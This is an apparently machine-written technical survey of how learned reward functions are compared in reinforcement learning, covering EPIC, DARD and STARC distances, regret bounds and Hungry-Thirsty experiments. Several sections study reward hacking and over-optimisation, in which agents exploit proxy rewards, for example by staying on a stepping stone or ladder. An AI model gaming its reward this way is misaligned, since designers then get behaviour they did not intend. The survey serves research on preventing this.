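Including impossible transitions may do no harm when the reward is a formula, because the formula gives a sensible value for any pair of states. A neural network trained on real transitions has had no training on impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network's output for that transition is arbitrary, but EPIC averages it in with the rest.

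Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's structure and draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that the agent can reach from s in one step, and S″ is a state that it can reach from s′. The last term is a compromise, because S″ might not be reachable from S′, but the two states are at least near each other. The comparison then uses the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

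Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent crosses a space full of moving balls, and in Reacher, where a simulated robot arm reaches for a target. They ran each experiment with five random seeds. One of their rewards equals the shaped true reward on possible transitions and returns noise on impossible ones. They also trained one network on labeled real transitions and another on labeled pairs of random states, which included impossible transitions. The distances below use random coverage.

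| Reward | EPIC, Balls | DARD, Balls | Return, Balls | EPIC, Reacher | DARD, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Fitted to labels, random pairs | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Fitted to labels, real transitions | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
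| Learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the reward fitted to real transitions (0.165 against 0.182), but policies trained on the preference reward earned 32.8, compared with 82.3 for those trained on the other. DARD ranked the two correctly. In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gave the reward fitted to real transitions a distance of 0.690, larger than the noisy reward's, although policies trained on it performed about as well as any. That result was partly by design, because Wulfe and colleagues chose input features for that task that they knew would go wrong on impossible transitions.

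DARD's advantage is in ranking rewards, and the size of its distances is a poor guide to the size of the loss in return. In Reacher, a rise in distance from 0.050 to 0.064 came with a 60% loss of return, while in Bouncing Balls a rise from 0.028 to 0.110 came with a 10% loss.

The top row of the table is also a problem for any such distance. In Bouncing Balls, the policy trained on the true reward was the worst of the six, earning 9.6. The policy trained on a shaped copy of that reward, at a distance of zero, earned 12.0. Like the TAC, both distances ignore shaping by design, so neither reflects that a shaped reward is easier to learn from.

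Unlike EPIC, DARD assumes that the environment will stay the same after training. It also needs a model of the environment. When Wulfe and colleagues replaced the accurate model with a learned one, the distances remained predictive, but in Reacher with expert coverage they were lower, because the rewards there were sensitive to small errors in the predicted states. DARD also works badly when rewards are smooth and time steps are short, as when a robot's reward is the negative of its distance to a goal. Every available action then has nearly the same reward, so mostly noise remains after DARD subtracts the local averages. Wulfe and colleagues saw this problem in PointMaze, the task on which EPIC had done well.

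### STARC

Skalse and colleagues define a whole family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics. Each member has three steps.

1. Canonicalise. Map each reward to a standard form that removes potential-based shaping and one further change that makes no difference. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Paying 2 for the first and 0 for the second has the same expected value as paying 1 for each, so no policy's expected return changes. EPIC and DARD treat those two rewards as different. STARC treats them as the same.
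2. Normalise. Divide the standard form by its own size, for example the square root of the sum of its squares (the L2 norm), so that rescaling has no effect. If the standard form is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, for example with the L2 norm again.

The canonical form that Skalse and colleagues use most is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

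S′ is drawn from the environment's transition rule, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The result is the advantage of action a under that policy, so VAL compares rewards by how much better or worse than average they make each action. In the two-cell world, a random policy's value under the shaped copy is 1 at Start and −19 at Goal. The reward for the step from Goal to Goal becomes −9 + 19 − 9.5 = 0.5, the same as under EPIC.

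A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in the given environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on regret.

They tested the family on randomly generated worlds with 32 states, four actions and a γ of 0.95. For 49,152 pairs of random rewards, they computed 223 measures and the regret from following the optimal policy for the wrong reward. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. For VAL, it was 0.856 with the L2 norm and 0.873 with the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values.

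EPIC is at a disadvantage in this test because it ignores the environment in which the regret arises. That can't fully explain its performance, because DARD uses the environment and did hardly better. The correlation also depends heavily on details of the calculation. It fell from 0.778 to 0.052 when Skalse and colleagues kept EPIC's canonical form but switched to norms based on the largest single value.

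The experiment tested the distances on many more rewards than the maze and robot-arm experiments did, but it was an easier test. The regret compares optimal policies, whether or not an algorithm could have learned them. Random rewards in random worlds also may not resemble the mistakes that designers or neural networks make.

In a continuous environment, the distances have to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. Skalse and colleagues compared five hand-written rewards in Reacher, without training any policies. They estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy at about 0.90, when it should be 0. Their estimate for the true reward and its negative was 1.71, when it should be 2, the maximum. A reward with a second, less important target was 1.26 from the true reward and a random one was 1.38, so the order was as expected even though noise had narrowed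 the range of distances.

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating V takes an iterative computation, when the reason for comparing rewards directly was to avoid heavy computation. The objection has some merit because V has to be estimated again for every candidate reward, but evaluating one fixed random policy is usually much easier than finding a good one.

### Missing transitions

Real data sets lack most transitions, including many that are possible. EPIC's usual estimate sums the available rewards but divides by the number a complete data set would contain, which in effect counts each missing reward as zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated this in a world with eight states, using a thousand randomly shaped copies of a reward that was 1 everywhere. With complete data, all the copies had the same canonical form, as they should. With about a third of the transitions missing, the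 canonical value of one transition had a standard deviation of 2.84 across the copies, which rose to 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over states that follow one another in the data. This leaves some shaping behind, so the canonical form has four more terms to cancel it. On a 20 by 20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls, they drew separate samples from a reward and its shaped copy, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD approached zero with less data than EPIC or DARD needed. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the samples covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, and EPIC did hardly better than a comparison that did not try to remove shaping.

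A second experiment used the distances to identify which agent had produced a reward, by finding the most similar rewards from known agents. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. In the strategy game StarCraft II, with the game's own score as the reward, SRRD was 76.5% accurate, DARD 69.5% and EPIC 67.4%. Neither experiment trained policies on the rewards, so SRRD's ability to predict policy performance remains untested.

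### Rewards designed from scratch

In PointMaze, all four methods learned from data generated using the true reward, so a successful method should produce a reward close to it. Rewards designed independently of the true reward are harder to judge by their distance from it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes reward functions as code, an algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. The model is not given the environment's own reward function. The resulting policies vary widely. In one round of a button-pressing task for a robot arm, the policies trained on eight generated rewards had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

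A generated reward can be far from the supplied one and still be good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) notes that EPIC can rate two rewards as different even when their optimal policies are similar. A language model writing a reward from scratch can reward a button press in many ways, and few of them will differ from the supplied reward only by shaping. EPIC may therefore be better suited to judging attempts to recover a particular reward than to comparing independent designs.

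The supplied reward may also be a poor measure of the intended behaviour. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the supplied reward, and the only raters, two of the paper's authors, found all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned similar amounts, and that result doesn't depend on the raters' judgement. The problem looks smaller in MT10, a set of ten robot-arm tasks, where human ratings of task completion agreed fairly well with the benchmark score (correlation 0.78).

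### Without a true reward

All these distances require a true reward or a substitute for it. A designer who had written down the true reward could train on it or on a shaped copy. The distances are therefore most useful for testing reward-learning methods on tasks where the true reward is known, before applying those methods to tasks where it isn't.

Researchers sometimes prefer the TAC to training policies even when they have a true reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to compare learned rewards with the true reward, arguing that training policies would take too many resources and would show only what each reward ranks highest. Its stated aim is to produce aligned rewards rather than rewards that can train policies.

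Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to evaluate a reward when the true reward is unknown. The first is to learn a proxy reward from a large set of human data and measure how far other rewards are from it. EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.1 of the true reward and a candidate is within 0.2 of the proxy, the candidate is within 0.3 of the true reward. But showing that the proxy is within 0.1 requires knowing the true reward for at least a limited number of transitions.

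The second approach is to train several reward models by different methods or on different data and see which of them agree. Gleave and colleagues argue that a large cluster of similar models is more likely to be correct, because several methods produced it independently. But models trained on judgments from the same biased raters could be just as close to one another.

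## Does a well-aligned reward guarantee a good optimal policy?

If a candidate reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, both have the same optimal policy, so replacing the true reward with the candidate does not itself cause regret.

Few rewards meet that condition. Skalse and colleagues, who introduced the STARC distances, rely on a theorem that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment only if they differ just by positive rescaling, potential-based shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave its expected reward unchanged. A reward written by hand or learned from data will usually differ from the intended one in other ways too.

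A reward that ranks every individual trajectory correctly can still produce a bad optimal policy when outcomes are random. The driving reward had a TAC of 1 on its three individual trajectories. But if every drive carries a 10% risk of a crash, the agent can't be sure of driving safely, and the optimal policy under that reward is to drive, although the expert would rather park. When outcomes are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, a correct ranking of all trajectories guarantees the right optimal policy, because the agent can pick the best trajectory.

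### What a high average score leaves open

Real scores fall short of 1, and a score slightly below 1 is compatible with the worst possible choice. Suppose there are N trajectories and no ties, which makes N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A candidate reward puts the worst trajectory first and orders all the others correctly. The misplaced trajectory appears in N − 1 pairs, and the reward gets all of those wrong and every other pair right. The TAC is 1 minus twice the share of wrong pairs:

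TAC = 1 − 2(N − 1) / [N(N − 1)/2] = 1 − 4/N.

The TAC is 0.6 with 10 trajectories and 0.96 with 100. A TAC of 0.96 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 98%, but an agent that maximises this reward still picks the worst trajectory.

Now suppose the reward puts the best trajectory first and reverses all the others. The N − 1 pairs that include the best trajectory are right and the rest are wrong, so

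TAC = 2(N − 1) / [N(N − 1)/2] − 1 = 4/N − 1.

The score is −0.6 for 10 trajectories and −0.96 for 100, yet an agent that maximises this reward picks the best trajectory. A high score is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a good choice.

The same counting shows how much a TAC score can guarantee. If the trajectory the reward ranks first is actually the kth best, the reward must order at least k − 1 pairs wrongly, so its TAC is at most 1 − 4(k − 1)/[N(N − 1)]. With 100 trajectories, a TAC of 0.99 therefore guarantees only that the top-ranked trajectory is among the best 25. The guarantee is this weak because the TAC weights all pairs equally, while the result of maximisation depends only on which trajectory is ranked first.

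These calculations treat the trajectories as the available choices, but the agent actually chooses a policy. A reward function assigns reward to single steps, and trajectories share steps, so a reward function that greatly overvalues one bad trajectory will probably overvalue similar ones and rank more pairs incorrectly. However, the optimal policy may produce trajectories outside the sample, and the score provides no direct evidence about those.

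### EPIC's bound on regret

The distances between reward functions come with theorems about regret. Gleave and colleagues prove that if a candidate reward is at EPIC distance D from the true reward R, the regret from following the candidate's optimal policy is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution, the collection of transitions used to compute the distance, represents what optimal policies do. At any time step, the probability that either optimal policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's share of the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy is certain to make a transition at some step, and that transition makes up a thousandth of the coverage distribution, K is at least 1,000.

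The bound shrinks to zero as the distance does, and it applies even to environments the designer has never tried, as long as the coverage condition holds there. It can also be very loose. Hungry-Thirsty on the 4 by 4 grid has 64 states and six actions, which gives 64 × 6 × 64 = 24,576 conceivable transitions. If the coverage distribution gives them all equal weight, K can be as large as 24,576. If the size of the true reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is measured by its root mean square, about 0.7, the bound is roughly 278,000 × D/(1 − γ). Rewards in this environment lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), and the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.000004.

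If K were 1, its lowest possible value, a distance below 0.09 would be enough. The two learned rewards that trained good policies in PointMaze had distances between 0.026 and 0.069, so whether the theorem gives a meaningful guarantee at such distances depends largely on coverage. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering plausible transitions broadly and leaving out unlikely or impossible ones, because this lowers K.

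### The objection to EPIC and the STARC bounds

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's bound measures regret relative to the wrong quantity. A designer wants to know how much return a policy loses as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies' true returns. EPIC's bound instead uses the size of the reward function, which can be enormous even when that gap is tiny.

Two rewards can share huge values on transitions that can't happen and have opposite signs on all those that can. The shared values dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to zero, even though the best policy under one reward is the worst under the other. EPIC's regret bound still holds, because the huge values also inflate ‖R‖₂, but it is too loose to be useful. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, EPIC fails to bound regret from above when regret is measured as a share of the range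 of possible returns.

EPIC doesn't bound regret from below either, and here the two groups agree. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could give a lower bound in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, all policies earn the same return and regret is zero under any reward.

STARC distances get round this by fixing the environment. Let d be a STARC distance between the true reward and a candidate. Skalse and colleagues prove two results:

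- If the candidate reward ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, then switching from A to B loses at most U × d × the range.
- For some pair of policies that the candidate reward ranks this way, the switch loses at least L × d × the range.

U and L are positive constants that don't depend on the two rewards. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. DARD has no such guarantee. The paper that introduced it gives no regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues show that DARD can be positive for two rewards that rank all policies identically, because impossible transitions still affect its last term.

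A large STARC distance doesn't prove that the optimal policy is bad, because the worst case in the lower bound covers every switch that raises the candidate return, including switches between two mediocre policies. For example, a reward that ranks the best option first and reverses the order of the rest is far from the true reward, and some switches under it greatly reduce the true return, but its optimal policy is right. The upper bound doesn't prove that the optimal policy is good unless U × d is below 1, and the theorem shows that U exists but doesn't give its value for a given environment.

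### Low error and high regret

Designers who learn a reward from data usually check its error on held-out data from the same source. A low error gives less assurance than a small STARC distance, because the check covers only the behaviour in the data. Skalse and colleagues note that optimising a reward necessarily changes the distribution of behaviour, and the learned reward may then no longer match the true one.

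A learned reward can have a small average error and still lead to the largest possible regret. For example, an agent chooses among 1,000 options with true values between 0 and 1, and the data represent all of them equally. The learned reward is exact for 999 options, but gives the worst one, whose true value is 0, a value of 2. The average error is only 2/1,000, or 0.002, but the optimal policy under the learned reward always picks the worst option. It picks that option 1,000 times as often as the option appears in the data, and the constant K in EPIC's bound captures this ratio.

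More data from the same source would not necessarily help. In PointMaze, the Mirage reward looked almost perfect on random or expert data alone. Data that included the behaviour of Mirage's optimal policy would have revealed the flaw, but a designer can normally collect such data only after training a policy on the reward.

### When optimisation can't do harm

Instead of a perfect ranking, a designer might require only that increasing the candidate return never reduces the true return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if some policy has a strictly higher return than another under one reward and a strictly lower return under the other. Otherwise the pair is unhackable and meets the designer's requirement.

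"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a candidate reward that assigns 1 each to the attic and bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable. A candidate that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (truly worth 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (truly worth 2). If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a candidate that assigns 1 to each is also hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (truly worth 3).

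Hackability is different from having the wrong optimal policy. In the last case, the pair is hackable even though the optimal policy under both rewards is to clean all three rooms. In the first case, the pair is unhackable, but a robot that skips the kitchen is still optimal under the candidate reward.

Almost no pairs of reward functions are unhackable once the robot can act at random. For example, under the candidate that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 has an expected return of 0.5, and cleaning the kitchen for certain has a return of 0. The true returns are 0.5 and 1, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

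The proof is easiest for policies that can choose at random between two plans at the start and then follow the chosen one. If the pair is unhackable and neither reward gives every policy the same return, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions produces every return in between. Any other policy has the same return as one mixture under the true reward and as one under the candidate. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them has a higher return than the policy under one reward and a lower return under the other, which makes the pair hackable. Each policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

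The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under a reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic, but it changes if we consider a finite list of policies. For any such list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable candidate reward that neither matches the true ranking nor gives every policy the same return.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts pairs of policies that training may never reach, and they stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement too restrictive and argues that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for the true return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives one such definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a candidate that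 correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true return than the reference policy. This is closer to a designer's decision, because it compares the optimised policy with one the designer could use instead.

### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Training on a candidate reward whose optimal policy is bad may still improve the true return at first, then lower it later. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this over-optimisation geometrically. They describe a policy by its visit counts, which are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each count by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results gives the expected return. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners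 belong to deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the optimal policy is the corner farthest in that direction.

Suppose the cleaning robot has one hour to divide between the kitchen and the bedroom. The true reward is 2 per hour in the kitchen and 1 per hour in the bedroom, and the candidate reward swaps these values. The robot starts idle.

| Stage | Kitchen | Bedroom | Candidate return | True return |
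|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 min | 0 min | 0 | 0 |
| The hour is full | 20 min | 40 min | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Optimal under the candidate | 0 min | 60 min | 2 | 1 |

At first, the robot raises the candidate return fastest by adding two minutes in the bedroom for each minute in the kitchen, and the true return rises too. Once the hour is full, the robot can raise the candidate return further only by taking time from the kitchen, which lowers the true return.

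In general, if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90° (after removing any part that can't affect the ranking of policies), the first stretch of steepest ascent from inside the solid raises the true return. Each time the path reaches a new face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true return. This risk is smaller when the angle is small, so closer alignment makes over-optimisation less likely.

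Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimizing a candidate reward first raises and then lowers the true return in small grids, trees and random environments. For each environment, they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random and blended them in different proportions to make the candidate rewards. They then solved for policies directly, enforcing progressively less randomness, so failures of learning could not affect the results. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, but that frequency depends on how they drew the rewards.

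They also derived a rule for stopping optimisation before the true return falls. If the angle between the rewards is at most θ, optimisation should stop when the gain in candidate return per unit of change in visit counts falls below sin θ times the size of the candidate reward. For the robot, θ is about 37°, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. The gain is 2.24 per unit until the hour is full and 0.71 after that, so optimisation stops at the peak of the true return.

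The rule prevented a fall in the true return in every experiment, but it often stops while the true return is still rising, because it is designed to be safe for every possible true reward within the angle θ. Stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A very small error in the reward can make the policy that is optimal for it the worst one under the true reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a world with three states: a common state, a stepping stone and a goal. In the common state, each attempt to move on succeeds with probability ε. On the stepping stone, the agent can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the common state. The true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 on the stepping stone and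 M at the goal. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a round trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. That is about 0.19 per step, the best average available. An agent that stays on the stepping stone gets −1 per step, the worst possible.

Suppose the designer changes the reward on the stepping stone from −1 to 1 to encourage progress. A round trip now earns 21, or 0.21 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. The optimal policy under this reward is to walk to the stepping stone and stay there forever.

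The two rewards are nearly identical by the usual measures. Their correlation across the three states is 0.996, which gives an EPIC distance of about 0.04 with uniform coverage. Learned rewards that trained good policies in PointMaze had distances in the same range. Comparing whole behaviours would have revealed the error. If an expert ranked making round trips, staying in the common state and staying on the stepping stone, in that order, the candidate would put the worst of the three first, giving a TAC of 1 − 4/3, or −0.33.

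How much harm the error does depends on the environment. If ε were 1/15, a round trip would take 17 steps and earn an average of 21/17 (about 1.24) per step under the candidate reward. That is more than the agent would earn by staying on the stepping stone, so the same error would be harmless. Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often, and it can remain in states that lead to reward but are unrewarding in themselves.

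Potential-based shaping would encourage progress safely here, because without discounting it pays no bonus for staying on the stepping stone.

Learning from human preferences can produce the same error even with unlimited data and no labelling mistakes. Suppose a person compares two steps from the same state and judges each by the long-run value of the state it leads to. The standard method assumes that the person judged only the immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the comparisons link all the states, the method learns each state's value as its reward, up to a constant. With M = 20, ε = 0.01 and the common state's reward set to 0, the learned reward is about 18.6 on the stepping stone and 19.8 at the goal. This reward predicts the person's choices as well as any reward could, but its optimal policy is again to stay on the stepping stone.

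People who compare longer trajectories produce a blend of reward and value. In the three-state world, a blend with about 6% value is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this world, and they expect real learned rewards to mix the two less neatly. They point to similar behavior in experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, and under a learned reward it stayed at the top indefinitely.

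### When a bound is informative

The three-state world also helps explain when a regret bound is useful. Describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, and let v be the change in those shares from the candidate's optimal policy to the true optimal policy. Since v can't raise the candidate return, it makes an angle of at least 90° with the candidate reward. If the true reward is within an angle θ of the candidate, v makes an angle of at least 90° − θ with the true reward. The regret is therefore at most

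‖R‖ · ‖v‖ · sin θ,

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward after subtracting its average, and ‖v‖ is the length of v.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the two rewards are 5° apart, ‖R‖ is 16.8 and ‖v‖ is at most 1.41. The bound is about 2.05, but the best and worst policies differ by only 1.19 in true return, so the bound is uninformative. It would rule out the worst policy only if the angle were below about 2.9°. The bound is loose because no policy can visit the goal often, so policies can differ greatly in where they spend their time but only slightly in true return. In an environment where large changes in behaviour always bring large changes in true return, a 5° angle would give a much stronger guarantee.

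Comparing two particular policies is easier than bounding the regret over all of them. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if switching policies raises the candidate return by at least sin θ times the size of the candidate reward, per unit of change in visit counts, then no true reward within the angle θ can rank the old policy higher. The same test works with shares of time in place of visit counts. In the three-state world, the threshold is about 1.38. Switching from staying in the common state to making round trips raises the candidate return by 8.6 per unit of change, so it is certain to be an improvement. Switching from round trips to staying on the stepping stone raises it by only 0.57, so the test gives no assurance about that switch, which is the one that lowers the true return.

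Either calculation needs an upper limit on the angle between the candidate reward and the true reward. The designer doesn't have the true reward, so this limit has to be estimated. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the amount of training data and the learning method, or on expert judgements if available. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. An estimate from recorded behaviour can easily be too low, because the recordings may not include the transitions that matter most, which are those the candidate's optimal policy would make.

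## Why can a well-aligned reward still train a poor policy?

The guarantees above concern the policy that is optimal under a candidate reward. A learning algorithm usually starts with a policy far from optimal, improves it in small steps using its own experience, and stops after a limited time. Two rewards that rank every policy identically can therefore lead the algorithm to very different results.

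### Exploration and credit assignment

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, illustrates the difficulties. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s, and updates it after each step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q in the next state].

The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random.

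Under the true reward of Hungry-Thirsty, [0, 0, 1, 1], an agent whose estimates all start at zero learns nothing until its first meal, because every update replaces zero with zero. If a thirsty agent starts at the water, three steps from the food, and acts at random, it has a 1 in 7,776 chance of choosing the right five actions in a row (drink, three moves, eat). If the food is nine steps away, the agent needs eleven right actions, and the chance is about 1 in 360 million. The agent can also reach the food by longer routes, which improves these odds, but it often gets thirsty again on the way.

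Even after the first meal, credit reaches the earlier actions slowly. With α at 0.05, the meal raises the estimate for eating from 0 to 0.05. The next time the agent steps onto the food, the estimate for that step rises to 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.0025. The credit shrinks about twentyfold with each step back towards the water, so the agent needs many meals before drinking looks worthwhile.

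Credit assignment is also hard in language-model training, where a reward model usually scores an answer only once, at the end. Each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an action. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that the first tokens of a long answer get especially noisy credit. Its formula supports only the weaker claim that early in training, when the algorithm can't yet predict the final score, every token's credit varies almost as much as that score, however little the token contributed.

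In a small world, these obstacles only delay learning, because Q-learning converges to the optimal policy given enough time and exploration. But a training run may end before it converges.

### Shaping and initial estimates

Potential-based shaping can speed up learning without changing how the reward ranks policies. For example, a designer could add shaping to [0, 0, 1, 1] with a potential of 1 when the agent isn't thirsty and 0 when it is. With γ at 0.99, quenching thirst adds 0.99 to the reward, each further step without thirst subtracts 0.01, and becoming thirsty again subtracts 1. The agent gets immediate feedback for drinking but can't gain by staying at the water, because it loses the bonus when thirst returns.

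In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) trace some well-known shaping failures to added rewards that are not potential-based. They prove that any change to the reward other than positive rescaling or adding a potential-based reward may make a suboptimal policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They also give methods for constructing potentials from subgoals or from the distance to a goal.

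Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why shaping affects learning but not the optimal policy. An agent trained with shaping makes the same updates as an agent trained without it whose initial Q-values include the potential. Shaping therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good. The agent needs less exploration when that guess is good and must unlearn it when it is bad.

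### The best reward for a limited agent

Singh and colleagues argue that the best reward for a limited agent may differ from the designer's own objective. They tried 3,240 sets of weights in the 6 by 6 version of Hungry-Thirsty, training Q-learning agents that lived for 75,000 steps. They scored each set by the number of steps without hunger, using the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best.

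Many rewards beat the best one that depended only on hunger. The simplest hunger-based rewards, including the true reward, pay a positive amount for steps without hunger and nothing otherwise, and they did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that these rewards encourage too little exploration. When value estimates start near zero and most steps have a small negative reward, actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. A reward that is never negative doesn't have this effect.

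The dense reward introduced earlier, [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], performed best. It lowers a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step when the agent is also thirsty. Performance peaked at that penalty and was quite sensitive to its size. Agents trained with some other rewards spent far more time free of thirst but ate too rarely.

In a second experiment, the best reward departed further from the designer's objective. Agents lived for 20,000 steps in a world with two boxes, and food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of their lives. Agents rewarded only for food learned nothing in the first half. The best of 54,000 rewards penalized a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half-open than when it was closed. Agents trained on it practised opening boxes before there was any food, so they were ready to eat as soon as it appeared.

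The winning Hungry-Thirsty reward still makes eating worth far more than drinking, so these results don't show that badly aligned rewards are better. Over 200 steps, an agent that stays at the water earns about −3 and one that is always thirsty earns −10, while each step without hunger earns at least 0.5. The search also chose the rewards that best suited one algorithm, and another algorithm might need less help from the reward.

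### Three rewards for Hungry-Thirsty

Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on a range of Hungry-Thirsty rewards to prepare a user study. For each reward, they used three closely related algorithms (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA), 18 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, and ten random seeds, for a total of 540 runs of 10,000 episodes each. The results below are the average number of steps without hunger in a 200-step episode at the end of training.

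| Weights | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 10, 10] | 49.7 | 34.3 |
| [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] | 51.8 | 37.0 |
| [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] | 1.6 | 7.6 |

The first two rewards are perfectly aligned with the task metric. If F is the number of steps without hunger, the undiscounted return is 10F under the first and 10F − 0.5(200 − F) = 10.5F − 100 under the second. Both returns increase with F and depend on nothing else, so they rank episodes exactly as the metric does. But agents trained on these rewards averaged only about half of the optimal policy's 96 steps without hunger.

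That comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, because the 96 comes from a layout with food and water in neighbouring corners, and the layout varied between runs. A rough calculation that reproduces the 96 gives only about 40 for the optimal policy when food and water are nine steps apart. Differences between layouts also explain some of the spread in the results. Slow learning still contributed to the shortfall. Over all 10,000 episodes, agents trained on the first two rewards averaged about 32 and 35 steps without hunger, well below their final performance.

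The second reward also allows a test of optimistic starting estimates. It equals 1.05 times the first reward minus 0.5 per step. With γ at 0.99, subtracting 0.5 per step is the same as shaping with a potential of 50 in every state, because 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5. By Wiewiora's result, this has the same effect as raising every initial estimate by 50. The average was only two steps higher, too small a difference to distinguish from chance given the spread.

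The third reward did much worse, although it also ranks the best behaviour first. The table gives undiscounted returns for four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steps without hunger | [0, 0, 10, 10] | [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] | [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging at the optimal rate | 96 | 960 | 908 | 91 or more |
| Eating 29 times, thirsty otherwise | 29 | 290 | 204.5 | 20 |
| Staying at the water | 0 | 0 | −100 | 35 |
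| Wandering, always thirsty | 0 | 0 | −100 | −10 |

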